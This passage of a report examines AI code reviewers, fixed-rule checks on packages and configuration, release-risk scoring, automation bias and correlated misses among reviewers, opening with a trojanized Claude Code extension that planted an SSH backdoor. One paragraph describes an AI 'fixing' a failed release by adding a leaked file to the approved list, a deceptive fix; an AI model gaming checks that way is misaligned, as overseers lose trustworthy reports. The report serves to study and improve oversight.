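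An attack in October 2026 shows how much can change inside an approved file. Someone published a malicious version of the Claude Code extension for the code editor VS Code on Open VSX, a public registry of extensions. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that only `extension.js` differed from the normal version. The file began with 66 added lines that gave the attacker remote access to the user's computer. The company behind the editor Cursor removed the extension from its own marketplace, according to Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026). A check against a list of approved file names would have missed this sabotage, just as it would miss a careless edit.

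Other fixed rules can narrow these gaps. A pipeline can compute a fingerprint of each file and compare it with the fingerprint from a trusted build, which would expose the 66 lines if the attacker had not also tampered with the build. It can also search for embedded source maps, which begin with a recognisable marker, and for passwords and keys in known formats. But no pattern can describe every sentence that a company would prefer to keep private. A comment such as "remove this once the Lisbon deal is signed" contains no forbidden word, and seeing the problem requires understanding the comment, which an AI can do.

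### Dividing the work

A fixed rule should catch a mistake if a team can define the forbidden state exactly enough for a simple program to recognise it. An AI reviewer is more useful when the check depends on what a piece of text means or what its author intended. The table applies this test to mistakes from this section and from the pipeline described earlier.

| Mistake | Can someone write down the forbidden state? | Suitable check |
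|---|---|---|
| Source map in a package | Yes, any file that isn't on the approved list | Fixed rule |
| New code missing from one of Knight's eight servers | Yes, any server running a different version | Fixed rule |
| Cloudflare's command with no environment named | Yes, a missing value | Fixed rule |
| Password inside an approved file | Partly, if the password has a known format | Fixed rule, then AI |
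| Free delivery for "more than £40" instead of "at least £40" | Only after someone has recorded the intended rule | AI, then a test for exactly £40 |
| Comment that reveals a secret deal | No | AI |
| Memory limit too low for real traffic | Only if someone knows how much the program needs | Measurement during a staged rollout |

The last row comes from KubeFM's *Why AI Code Review Fails in Kubernetes Platform Teams*, featuring Pronomita Dey, an engineer at the software company Intuit. Kubernetes is a system that runs software across many machines, and teams often configure it with templates that a tool fills in later. Dey finds that reviewers give these templates less scrutiny than application code. A fixed rule can confirm that a memory limit is present, but neither it nor an AI reading the same template can predict that the program will need more memory in production. Filling in the template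 before the review would help with some other errors, because the rule or the AI would then check the configuration that will actually run.

A fixed rule can take over checking for a mistake that an AI caught first. In the delivery example, once an AI has spotted the changed wording and the shop has confirmed what it wants, a programmer can add a test for an order of exactly £40. The test can then catch that error if it recurs, so nobody has to rely on an AI to notice it.

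AI's most valuable contribution to packaging may be helping to write the missing rules. A programmer could give an AI the build settings and the contents of the last good package, and ask for a check like the one above. The check should pass when the programmer runs it on the good package and fail on a copy with a source map added. A person then has to understand seven lines once, instead of trusting a new AI verdict at every release. If Anthropic's team had done this after the first leak in February 2025, the second would probably not have happened.

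It is risky to let an AI both write a rule and satisfy it. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of AI repairs to the files that define cloud systems, examines what it calls deceptive fixes and distinguishes removing the problem a scanner reported from making a repair that people can trust. In the packaging example, an AI asked to get a failed release working could simply add `cli.js.map` to the approved list, so changes to the list need approval from a person who knows why it exists.

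Fixed rules aren't always easier to maintain than an AI. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at Amazon's Prime Video that first wrote scripts to measure the size and complexity of code in three languages. The scripts kept breaking, so the team switched to Claude Sonnet 3.7. On 60 samples, the model's measurements had a correlation of 0.73 with those from the scripts, which is adequate for a statistical estimate but far too imprecise for a rule that blocks releases. The team kept using conventional analysers for violations of coding style, where they wanted consistency.

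### AI checks of configuration

There is much less research on AI and configuration than on AI and source code, and most of the configuration research doesn't test the kind of AI reviewer that teams now use. Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, warn that their results may not hold for code that is mostly configuration.

*Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Ciri, a tool that asks a language model whether a configuration file contains an error. With Claude 3 Opus, Ciri detected 45 of 51 real misconfigurations (88%), missed five and got one wrong. With GPT-4 Turbo, it detected 41. Ciri took 10 to 70 seconds per file, while running the software's tests with the new settings took 20 to 230 minutes. The researchers saw Ciri as a check to use before those tests, not a replacement for them.

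These are good results for models that are now very old, and current ones would presumably do better. But the counts cover only faulty configurations, so they don't show how often Ciri would raise a false alarm about a sound one. That matters a lot because most configuration changes are sound.

More recent work on Kubernetes has a different weakness. In *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, Ghorab and Saied (2026) trained several language models to recognise misconfigurations in files from GitHub. They counted a file as misconfigured if any of three existing rule-based scanners reported a problem. They also created extra faults, for example by changing a setting that stops a program from running with full administrator rights, and kept only those that a scanner detected.

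This method can't show whether language models find new kinds of misconfiguration that fixed rules miss, as Ghorab and Saied hope they can. If a model correctly reported a fault that all three scanners had missed, the scoring would count it as a false alarm. A perfect score would show only that the model had learned to reproduce the scanners' results. A team that wants to catch the faults the scanners detect can run the scanners, which are cheaper and give the same answer every time.

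Many teams also write code that a tool such as Terraform uses to create their servers, storage and access permissions. A mistake in this code can do harm immediately. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of code that makes a storage area public, which the tool then creates as written. The archive of Claude Code's source was in storage that outsiders could reach, although nobody has said publicly why it was open. Such mistakes are common. *TerraProbe* cites one study in which misconfigurations made up 27% of 360 bugs in infrastructure code, and another that found overly broad administrator rights in 84.5% of the Terraform projects surveyed. Scanners can check for overly broad rights because the pattern is well known, so many of these projects may need to run existing rules more than they need an AI.

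Most recent studies of AI and infrastructure code measure how well models write it, not how well they check what a person wrote. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), a typical example, models write Terraform code from a description and two fixed-rule scanners decide whether it is secure. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) cites evidence that even strong models often leave out required fields or misuse names when they work without feedback from tools, and argues for combining them with automatic policy checks. This is some support for using AI and fixed rules together, but it doesn't show how many human errors an AI reviewer would catch, and none of these studies tests an AI on the contents of a finished package.

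### Scoring the risk of a release

AI can also estimate how likely a change is to cause an outage, without necessarily identifying the fault. Nobody can define "risky" as a forbidden state in a fixed rule, so this requires statistics or judgement. The evidence for this use is better than the evidence on configuration, because large companies have measured these estimates against real incidents.

Meta uses such scores to decide which changes to hold back at sensitive times, such as weekends and the holiday shopping season. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares several models on changes made in 2023. The older method was logistic regression on about a dozen facts, such as how many files a change touched and how experienced its author was. The newer one was a version of Meta's Llama language model already trained on the company's code changes. The table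 gives the share of severe incidents that each would have caught.

| Share of changes held back | Logistic regression | Llama, not trained on past incidents | Llama, trained on past incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 12.1% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 75.7% | 88.5% |

The language model did worse than the simple regression before it was trained on which changes had caused incidents. After that training, it clearly beat the regression at the stricter settings, and it also did better in a part of Meta that had supplied none of its training data.

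Even the best model raises many false alarms because incidents are rare. The test data contained 181,052 changes and 305 severe incidents. Holding back the riskiest 10% of changes would have prevented about 129 of those incidents but delayed some 18,000 changes, or about 140 for each incident prevented. That can be worthwhile when the alternative is to freeze all changes, but it would be very annoying as a routine check. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, its engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have stopped, with minimal effect on the live system.

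Meta's later figures are harder to interpret. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents as an example of what the score aims for, not as a test result.

A score alone also doesn't tell an engineer what to fix. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to help by highlighting the parts of a change that received the most attention from Meta's model. In changes that had caused outages, the two top-ranked blocks of code included a faulty line 53.85% of the time and made up about a quarter of the change. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only about 26 changes. Engineers who tried the feature sent 55 pieces of feedback, 48 of them negative, and complained of highlights on test files and routine code. That is discouraging, though it isn't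 a fair survey, because unhappy users are more likely to write in.

Kurup and colleagues had a similar aim at Prime Video, which freezes releases during live sport. They collected 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each change with some background and six worked examples, and asked whether the change was risky. The model's recall was 77.9%, but its precision was only 15.7%. They then trained a conventional classifier on the measurements that Sonnet 3.7 and the style analysers had extracted. Its recall was about the same, at 78.8%, but its precision was 92.6%. Each method caught about 117 of the 149 risky changes, but the language model also flagged more than 600 safe ones, while the classifier flagged fewer than ten.

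The difference is striking, but it probably overstates how well the classifier would do in use. The researchers split their data at random rather than by date, so the classifier could learn from changes made after the ones it was scoring. They had not yet tried it on live releases. Precision also depends on how common incidents are. About 5% of the changes at Prime Video caused an incident, compared with about 0.2% at Meta. If the classifier made errors at the same rates on Meta's changes, only about a third of its warnings would be right. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may judge risk better when asked directly.

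All these figures are for code changes. Meta said in 2025 that configuration changes were another large cause of its incidents, and that it had begun building models to score them too. It said this work was at an earlier stage and gave no results.

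## What do an AI reviewer's comments and false alarms do to human reviewers?

An AI reviewer that only gives advice prevents harm if people act on its good comments, dismiss its bad ones and keep looking for the faults it missed. This is hard when serious faults are rare, because most alarms from even a fairly accurate reviewer will then be false.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of a team's changes contain a serious fault. The team's AI reviewer flags 72% of the faulty changes, which matches the recall of the best reviewer in CRBugBench, and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it flags about 14 of the 20 faulty ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so about 13% of its 112 flags are right.

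The precision, or the share of flags that are right, is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of changes that are faulty, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In the table, only one input changes at a time.

| Case | Faulty changes | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 72% | 10% | 13% |
| Much rarer faults | 0.2% | 72% | 10% | 1.4% |
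| Commoner faults | 10% | 72% | 10% | 44% |
| Lower recall | 2% | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| Perfect recall | 2% | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| More false alarms | 2% | 72% | 20% | 7% |
| Fewer false alarms | 2% | 72% | 2% | 42% |

Catching every fault would barely raise the share of flags that are right, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would more than triple that share. The rarity of faults matters just as much, which is why even Meta's best risk model would have delayed so many sound changes.

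The AI is much more likely to be right when it passes a change than when it flags one. In the starting case it passes 888 changes, and only about six of those are faulty. A human reviewer who approves everything the AI passes will be right more than 99% of the time, and so will rarely have a chance to notice that the AI misses over a quarter of the faults.

### Models that find fault with correct code

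Some slightly older models had false-alarm rates well above 10%. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected over 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. They gave five models the task description and one of the solutions, and asked whether the code met the requirement, without letting the models run it. The models often rejected correct code, an error that Jin and Chen call overcorrection. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct solutions, Gemini 2.0 Flash 34.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 58.5%.

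Asking for more detail usually made models reject more correct code. When the prompt also asked the model to explain any rejection and repair the code, GPT-4o rejected 87.9% of the correct MBPP solutions. The number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. If 2% of a team's changes were faulty, only about 2.3% of GPT-4o's rejections would be right, so the team would learn almost nothing from them. Claude's false rejection rate rose much less, to 62.3%.

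The prompt's wording may partly explain the effect. It asked for the verdict first and for an explanation and a repair only if the verdict was "no", which may have suggested that there was something to repair. Some rejections may also have been defensible, because MBPP's descriptions are often a single sentence and leave details open. But when Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48.2% claimed a logic error, often without an example that would show it, and 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Human reviewers can dismiss a minor complaint about naming at a glance, but they may need to work through the code to dismiss a false claim of a logic error.

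Current models seem to raise far fewer false alarms. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. The models could search and run the code. All 90 patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a check of every label showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches (6%). At its default effort setting, it also accepted 26 of the 55 wrong ones, although the researchers' AI coder classified many of these as failing only tests stricter than the task required.

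With those error rates, about 16% of Opus 5.5's rejections would be right if 2% of patches were wrong, and about 65% would be right if one in six were wrong. One in six is roughly the share of AI-written Django patches that pass the original tests and fail the stronger ones. Because the sample had only 35 correct patches, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Across that range, if 2% of patches were wrong, the share of rejections that were right would go from about 40% down to 5%. A team therefore can't tell from this study whether its reviewers would find the alarms worth reading.

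Some of the false alarms may have had some basis. The three models raised 27 of them across all effort settings, and most concerned behaviour that Django's official fix shares. A reviewer can correctly identify a weakness that doesn't justify blocking the change.

Raising the effort setting from low to high cut the number of wrong patches that Opus 5.5 accepted from 37 to 25 and added no false alarms. Each high-effort review cost about 12 cents. In Jin and Chen's experiment, a more demanding prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a team that wants a better reviewer should probably try a higher effort setting before a stricter prompt.

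### How often developers act on AI comments

In open-source projects, developers act on a much smaller share of AI comments than human ones. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,486 comments from four AI tools with 1,166 comments from people on the same 51 projects. The study used two language models to check whether later changes to the file addressed each comment. Developers had addressed 60% of the human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI ones, depending on the tool.

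These tools ran old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many of their comments were useless. In the most popular tool, 40.4% of the comments contained no specific suggestion. But even among specific comments, developers acted on about 75% of the human ones and at most 25% of the AI ones, so vagueness doesn't explain the whole gap.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues found a similar gap with newer tools in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Among suggestions that included replacement code, developers adopted 56.5% of those from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. But the agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so the number adopted was almost equal, at about 14,500 from people and 14,600 from agents. The agents also made about 73,000 suggestions that nobody adopted, compared with 11,000 from people.

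The highest figure comes from *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), a study of 4,335 pull requests at Beko, a home appliance maker that had introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4. Developers marked 73.8% of 1,408 AI comments as "resolved", which was supposed to mean that they had made the suggested change.

Beko's figure isn't comparable with the others, because the company required developers to label every comment. Someone in a hurry could choose "resolved" without changing anything, and the researchers concede this may have happened. They counted only 88 commits (saved sets of changes) between the AI's comments and the first human ones, and another 69 after that. One commit can deal with several comments, but these numbers are still low compared with the more than 1,000 comments marked "resolved".

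A low adoption rate can have at least three causes, which call for different responses. First, the comments may be wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a reply, and the most common reason for rejection was that the suggestion was incorrect (28.7%). Second, the suggestion may be unnecessary or the problem already handled, as in 16.4% of cases. At Beko, one developer complained of redundant comments each time the AI reviewed a revised pull request. Third, developers may fix the code in a different way, as they did in another 24.0% of Zhong's cases. The AI may have helped in those cases even though the suggestions count as rejected.

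The remaining possibility is distrust, which these data can't measure well. About 85% of conversations started by an AI agent ended with its first comment, so most developers never gave a reason. A developer who has stopped reading the AI's comments leaves the same record as one who reads each comment and rightly disagrees. To tell the difference, a team could have someone judge a sample of the ignored comments. If many are correct, the problem is probably distrust, and a more accurate model won't help until people start reading the comments again. Meta's engineers reacted similarly to health checks that fired too often.

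A high adoption rate isn't proof of quality either, since people can accept bad suggestions.

### Where reviewers look after reading an AI review

The best evidence on how AI comments change a human review is an experiment with 29 experienced developers, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024). The researchers planted 48 problems, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, in 12 small programs. The developers wrote 72 reviews. A third started without an earlier review, a third started from a review by GPT-4, and a third started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

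| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

People who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems than people working alone, but no more of the planted ones. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and focused on the places it had named, while people working alone commented on more of the code. In the online shop, a reviewer who starts from an AI comment about the new setting's name might study that line and miss the line where "at least" became "more than".

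GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. People working alone found about half, and people who read GPT-4's review first found 50%, so reading it first didn't help or hurt overall. If people and GPT-4 had worked separately and then combined their lists, they would have found about 71%, assuming they missed problems independently. The real figure would probably be lower, because bugs that are hard for people tend to be hard for AI too, but it would very likely still be above 50%.

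The additional problems that GPT-4 raised were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that people found by themselves averaged 1.8, and other problems that GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. One serious bug that GPT-4 missed was in a number-conversion program that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI reviews helped with low-severity issues but not with high-severity ones.

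That conclusion calls for some caution. The two raters agreed only modestly, and most of the planted problems affected how easy the code would be to maintain rather than what it did. The sample was also small, so although the estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them.

The AI review didn't make the developers more confident. It also didn't save them time, even with the complete list, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

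Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a current model, and Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, still cited it in October 2026 as the controlled evidence on the subject. A newer AI reviewer would name more of the right places, so following it would do less harm, but people might trust it more. The group with the complete list kept almost everything on it, but that list was always right, so the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed a fault it left out. The experiment didn't include the case that matters most now, an AI that finds most of the serious faults and misses a few.

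### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists described the underlying problem long before language models. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly about industrial plants, argued that automation leaves people with the jobs they do worst. They have to monitor a system that rarely goes wrong, although even a motivated person can't watch an uneventful display attentively for more than about half an hour. They also have to take over when the system fails, using skills they no longer practise.

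Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviewed later experiments and distinguished two overlapping effects. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output, or its lack of a warning, without looking for contrary evidence. It leads people to miss problems the system didn't report (errors of omission) and to follow its bad advice (errors of commission). Experts are prone to both effects, and training doesn't reliably remove them.

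Some evidence suggests that this carries over to modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The report adds that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

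The evidence from software is more mixed. The reviewers in Tufano's study clearly let the AI direct their attention, which could cause errors of omission, but they found as many of the planted problems as people working alone. The study can't show how often they followed bad advice, because the outside developers rated how severe the AI's points were, not whether they were true.

At Beko, one developer worried that reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The average number of human comments per pull request hardly changed after the bot was introduced, from 0.31 to 0.28. It fell from 0.37 to 0.08 in one project, where pull requests also closed in half the time, and rose from 0.14 to 0.29 in another. The large fall in the first project may be a sign of complacency, or the AI may have raised the points that people used to raise. A before-and-after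 comparison can't separate these explanations.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking study from 2026, researchers told software engineers that some of the code they were reviewing came from a language model. The engineers looked at that code for longer and reviewed it just as thoroughly. This doesn't contradict the worry at Beko, because a label that identifies AI-written code may put people on guard, while a favourable AI review may reassure them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias among reviewers of AI-written changes as a subject for future experiments.

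AI reviews probably narrow people's attention, but it has not been proven that they make people miss more serious bugs than before. Nobody has measured either effect in people who approve packages, configuration or releases. There is reason to expect these people to become complacent, because their tasks are repetitive, faults are rare and they often have other work to do.

An AI's approval can also mean less than it appears to. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 at low effort passed 18 of the 90 patches without reasoning first, and six of those approvals were wrong. A human reviewer who sees only "no issues found" can't tell such a review from a careful one.

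### What developers say in surveys

Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) thought AI could handle low-level problems and free them to consider larger ones. That division of labour would make sense if people are better than agents at spotting maintainability problems, as CRBugBench results hint. But *Level Up!* also found that AI-assisted coding adds to reviewers' work, and 56% of those surveyed agreed that authors now discuss designs less before submitting code. Tufano's experiment gives little reason to think that reviewers turn to larger problems unprompted once an AI has listed the small ones.

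Developers also disagree about what will happen to their skills. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects arguments that working with an AI makes people better reviewers, and others that handing reviews over to it takes away the practice they learn from. The latter argument applies Bainbridge's worry to code. Because the collection records practitioners' opinions, it can't show which side is right.

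Surveys by software vendors deserve more caution. Companies that sell testing or review tools often report how many developers release AI-written code without checking it, or how many managers blame such code for outages. These surveys record opinions. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as checking, and few of them can trace an outage to a skipped review. The vendor also chooses the questions and sells a product meant to fix the problem. Such a survey may give a team reason to examine its own records, but it doesn't establish how often unchecked code causes harm, or that human review has become a formality.

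Measurements of behaviour are better, though they can be ambiguous too. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Reviewers may have been reading more carefully, or they may have had so many changes waiting that each took longer. If they were overloaded, Parasuraman and Manzey would expect them to become complacent.

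### Changing what people see, and when

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own, so that it can't influence where the person looks. They didn't test this, but their results support it, since the reviewers who worked alone commented on a wider range of code.

Developers may not like reviewing code before they see the AI's comments. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar review two pull requests each. For one, the AI started by giving a summary and possible concerns. For the other, it only answered questions. The researchers chose the second arrangement partly because of the evidence that highlighted lines distract people from the rest of the code. The developers generally preferred the AI to go first, especially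 on large or unfamiliar changes. The experiment didn't measure how many bugs they found, so they may have preferred the arrangement that makes them less useful as a separate check.

Human-first review also wastes effort if reviewers spend time on typing errors that the AI would have caught. A team could avoid this by sending the AI's comments to the author, who fixes what is worth fixing before a colleague sees the change. Some of the WirelessCar developers wanted to use the AI in this way. The colleague would then review cleaner code with no AI comments to steer them, although they might review it less carefully because they know an AI has already checked it.

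A team can also show fewer comments and rank them. Sun and colleagues found that developers were more likely to act on AI comments that were short, included code and concerned a particular block of lines, and on comments from reviews that someone had requested. This is only a correlation, and developers who request a review are presumably more willing to act on it. But Claude Opus 5 caught far fewer of the CRBugBench bugs when only its first finding counted, so a limit of about five findings seems more sensible than one.

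Removing false alarms before anyone sees them would be better still. Jin and Chen propose having the model write a repair for each fault it reports, then running tests on both the original code and the repaired version. If the original passes every test, the reported fault is suspect. This method is only as good as the tests, and it suits source code better than settings whose effects appear only in the live system.

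The last remedy is to ask the human reviewer a specific question rather than for approval. In the shop, the question could be "What does a customer with an order of exactly £40 pay for delivery?" The reviewer has to look at the condition to answer. AI reviewers currently seldom ask such questions. Zhong and colleagues found that 87.7% of AI reviewers' comments on human-written code named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31.3% of human reviewers' comments.

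No experiment appears to have tested whether such questions help people find more faults. They plausibly would, because they make agreeing with the AI about as much work as disagreeing, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that effort matters. They might be especially useful for deployment, where the person approving a release often can't see the fault in a diff. Knight's technicians could have been required to enter the software version running on each of the eight servers, and Cloudflare's engineers to name the environment that their command had changed. If people could answer "yes, checked", they would soon do so out of habit, so each question should require a fact that they can get only by looking.

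## Is a second AI an independent check on the first?

A second AI reviewer can prevent harm only by catching faults the first one missed. Some proposals for AI approval depend on this, including Monperrus's, which has several agents review a change. The more often the reviewers miss the same faults, the less protection the extra ones add.

### The joint miss rate

Two checks are independent if knowing that one missed a fault doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. The joint miss rate is the share of faults that every check in a set fails to report. For two checks, A and B, it is

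P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose a team's code contains 1,000 faults, half of them easy to find and half hard. AI reviewers A and B each miss 10% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones, so each misses 50 + 250 = 300, or 30%. Most of the 300 faults that A misses are hard, so B misses 43% of them: 5 of the 50 easy ones and 125 of the 250 hard ones, or 130 altogether. That means 13% of the 1,000 faults get past both reviewers. If their misses were independent across all the faults, the figure would be 30% × 30% = 9%.

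The reviewers in this example never influenced each other, and their only shared weakness is that both are more likely to miss hard faults. That is enough to make their joint miss rate higher than the 9% we get by multiplying their separate rates. If they also learned from the same material or read the same misleading comment, the joint rate would be higher still, up to 30%. It can also be lower than 9% if B is especially good at catching the faults A tends to miss.

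### A person and an AI

Human reviewers missed 50% of the open-source bugs in CRBugBench, and Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 14% of the bugs. But Opus 5 missed 35.8% of the bugs that people had missed, so both missed 17.9% (50% × 35.8%), and together they caught 82.1%.

The gap between 14% and 17.9% may partly reflect how Yang and colleagues collected the two groups of bugs, as well as shared difficulty. They took the caught bugs from review comments but traced the missed ones back from later repairs. If the tracing sometimes picked the wrong change, no reviewer could have found the bug there, and the AI would wrongly seem to share a human blind spot.

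The benefit of adding a person also depends on the benchmark's even split between bugs that people caught and bugs they missed. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught. People therefore add about 10 points to the AI's recall if they catch half of all bugs, but only about 4 if they catch a fifth.

### More reviews from AI

Yang and colleagues also tried adding AI reviews to a single review by GPT-5.6 sol. In one setup, another agent refined the first agent's review. In others, a coordinating agent merged three or five separate reviews, either all by GPT-5.6 sol or one each by GPT-5.6 sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the last setup, a coordinating agent chose several lines of enquiry and assigned them to sub-agents. The table counts the first five findings, and the costs are averages over the two groups of bugs.

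| Setup | Recall on bugs caught before merge | Recall on bugs found after merge | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| One review, refined by another agent | 67.1% | 52.0% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by the same model | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by the same model | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
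| Sub-agents | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.44 |
| One review with instructions to be comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

Five reviews by one model raised overall recall by 4.7 points at five and a half times the cost. Three reviews by different models raised it by 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for three by the same model. That one-point difference is probably too small to mean much, but the results give no evidence that mixing models is better than repeating one. On the bugs that people had caught, the mixed group did worse than Opus 4.8 alone, which found 70.0% of them.

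A team could do better by changing the single reviewer's instructions or model. One review with the more comprehensive instructions slightly outperformed five merged reviews at about a sixth of the cost, and one review by Opus 5 beat every setup in the table for $2.97.

Even so, the three models may have missed different bugs, because the coordinating agent could have dropped correct findings when it merged the reviews. The merged lists from different models averaged 2.9 findings on the first group of bugs and 3.8 on the second, hardly more than the 2.7 and 3.6 from a single review. If an agent discards whatever only one reviewer noticed, it loses the findings that justify having a second reviewer. But keeping every finding increases false alarms. If two reviewers each flag 10% of sound changes, and their false alarms are independent, together they will flag 19%.

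### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

Many developers have one company's model write code and another's review it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard programming contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and always had to produce a complete final program. Hidden tests checked both the draft and the final version.

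| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Programs that passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 83, then 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 83, then 98 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 106, then 96 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106, then 106 |

Codex made Claude's work worse overall when we count regressions (working drafts that the reviewer broke) as well as fixes. Counting only the fixes would make every pairing look worthwhile. In one case, Codex replaced a correct method of finding medians with one that failed. The instruction to produce a program every time probably encouraged such rewrites. A reviewer that only comments can't break code directly, but an author might follow its bad advice.

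These results give little support to the idea that a different model is better at finding a model's mistakes than the model itself. Codex repaired almost two-thirds of its own failures on a second look. Claude repaired more of them, but it was also the stronger programmer, and at least one of its repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading Codex's program, rather than fixing a real bug. On Claude's ten failures, where a fresh perspective should have helped most, Codex fixed no more than Claude did, although ten is too few to settle the question.

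Starting with the better model was again the cheapest option. Claude alone solved 106 problems at 23 cents each, while Codex with Claude as its reviewer solved 104 at 44 cents each. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so the study can't show how the pairings would do on a change to a large codebase, let alone on a release.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same question long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that teams working apart would make unrelated mistakes. The Airbus A310 airliner, for example, used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

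*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with joint failures.

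About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from different universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on misunderstandings of geometry, not on the specification.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that some joint failures occurred because the same unusual input triggered seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. It adds that a NASA team reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs.

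Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one, so a designer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated how safe the system was.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Using 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Changing the tool, model or language didn't remove the overlap. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be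 much smaller.

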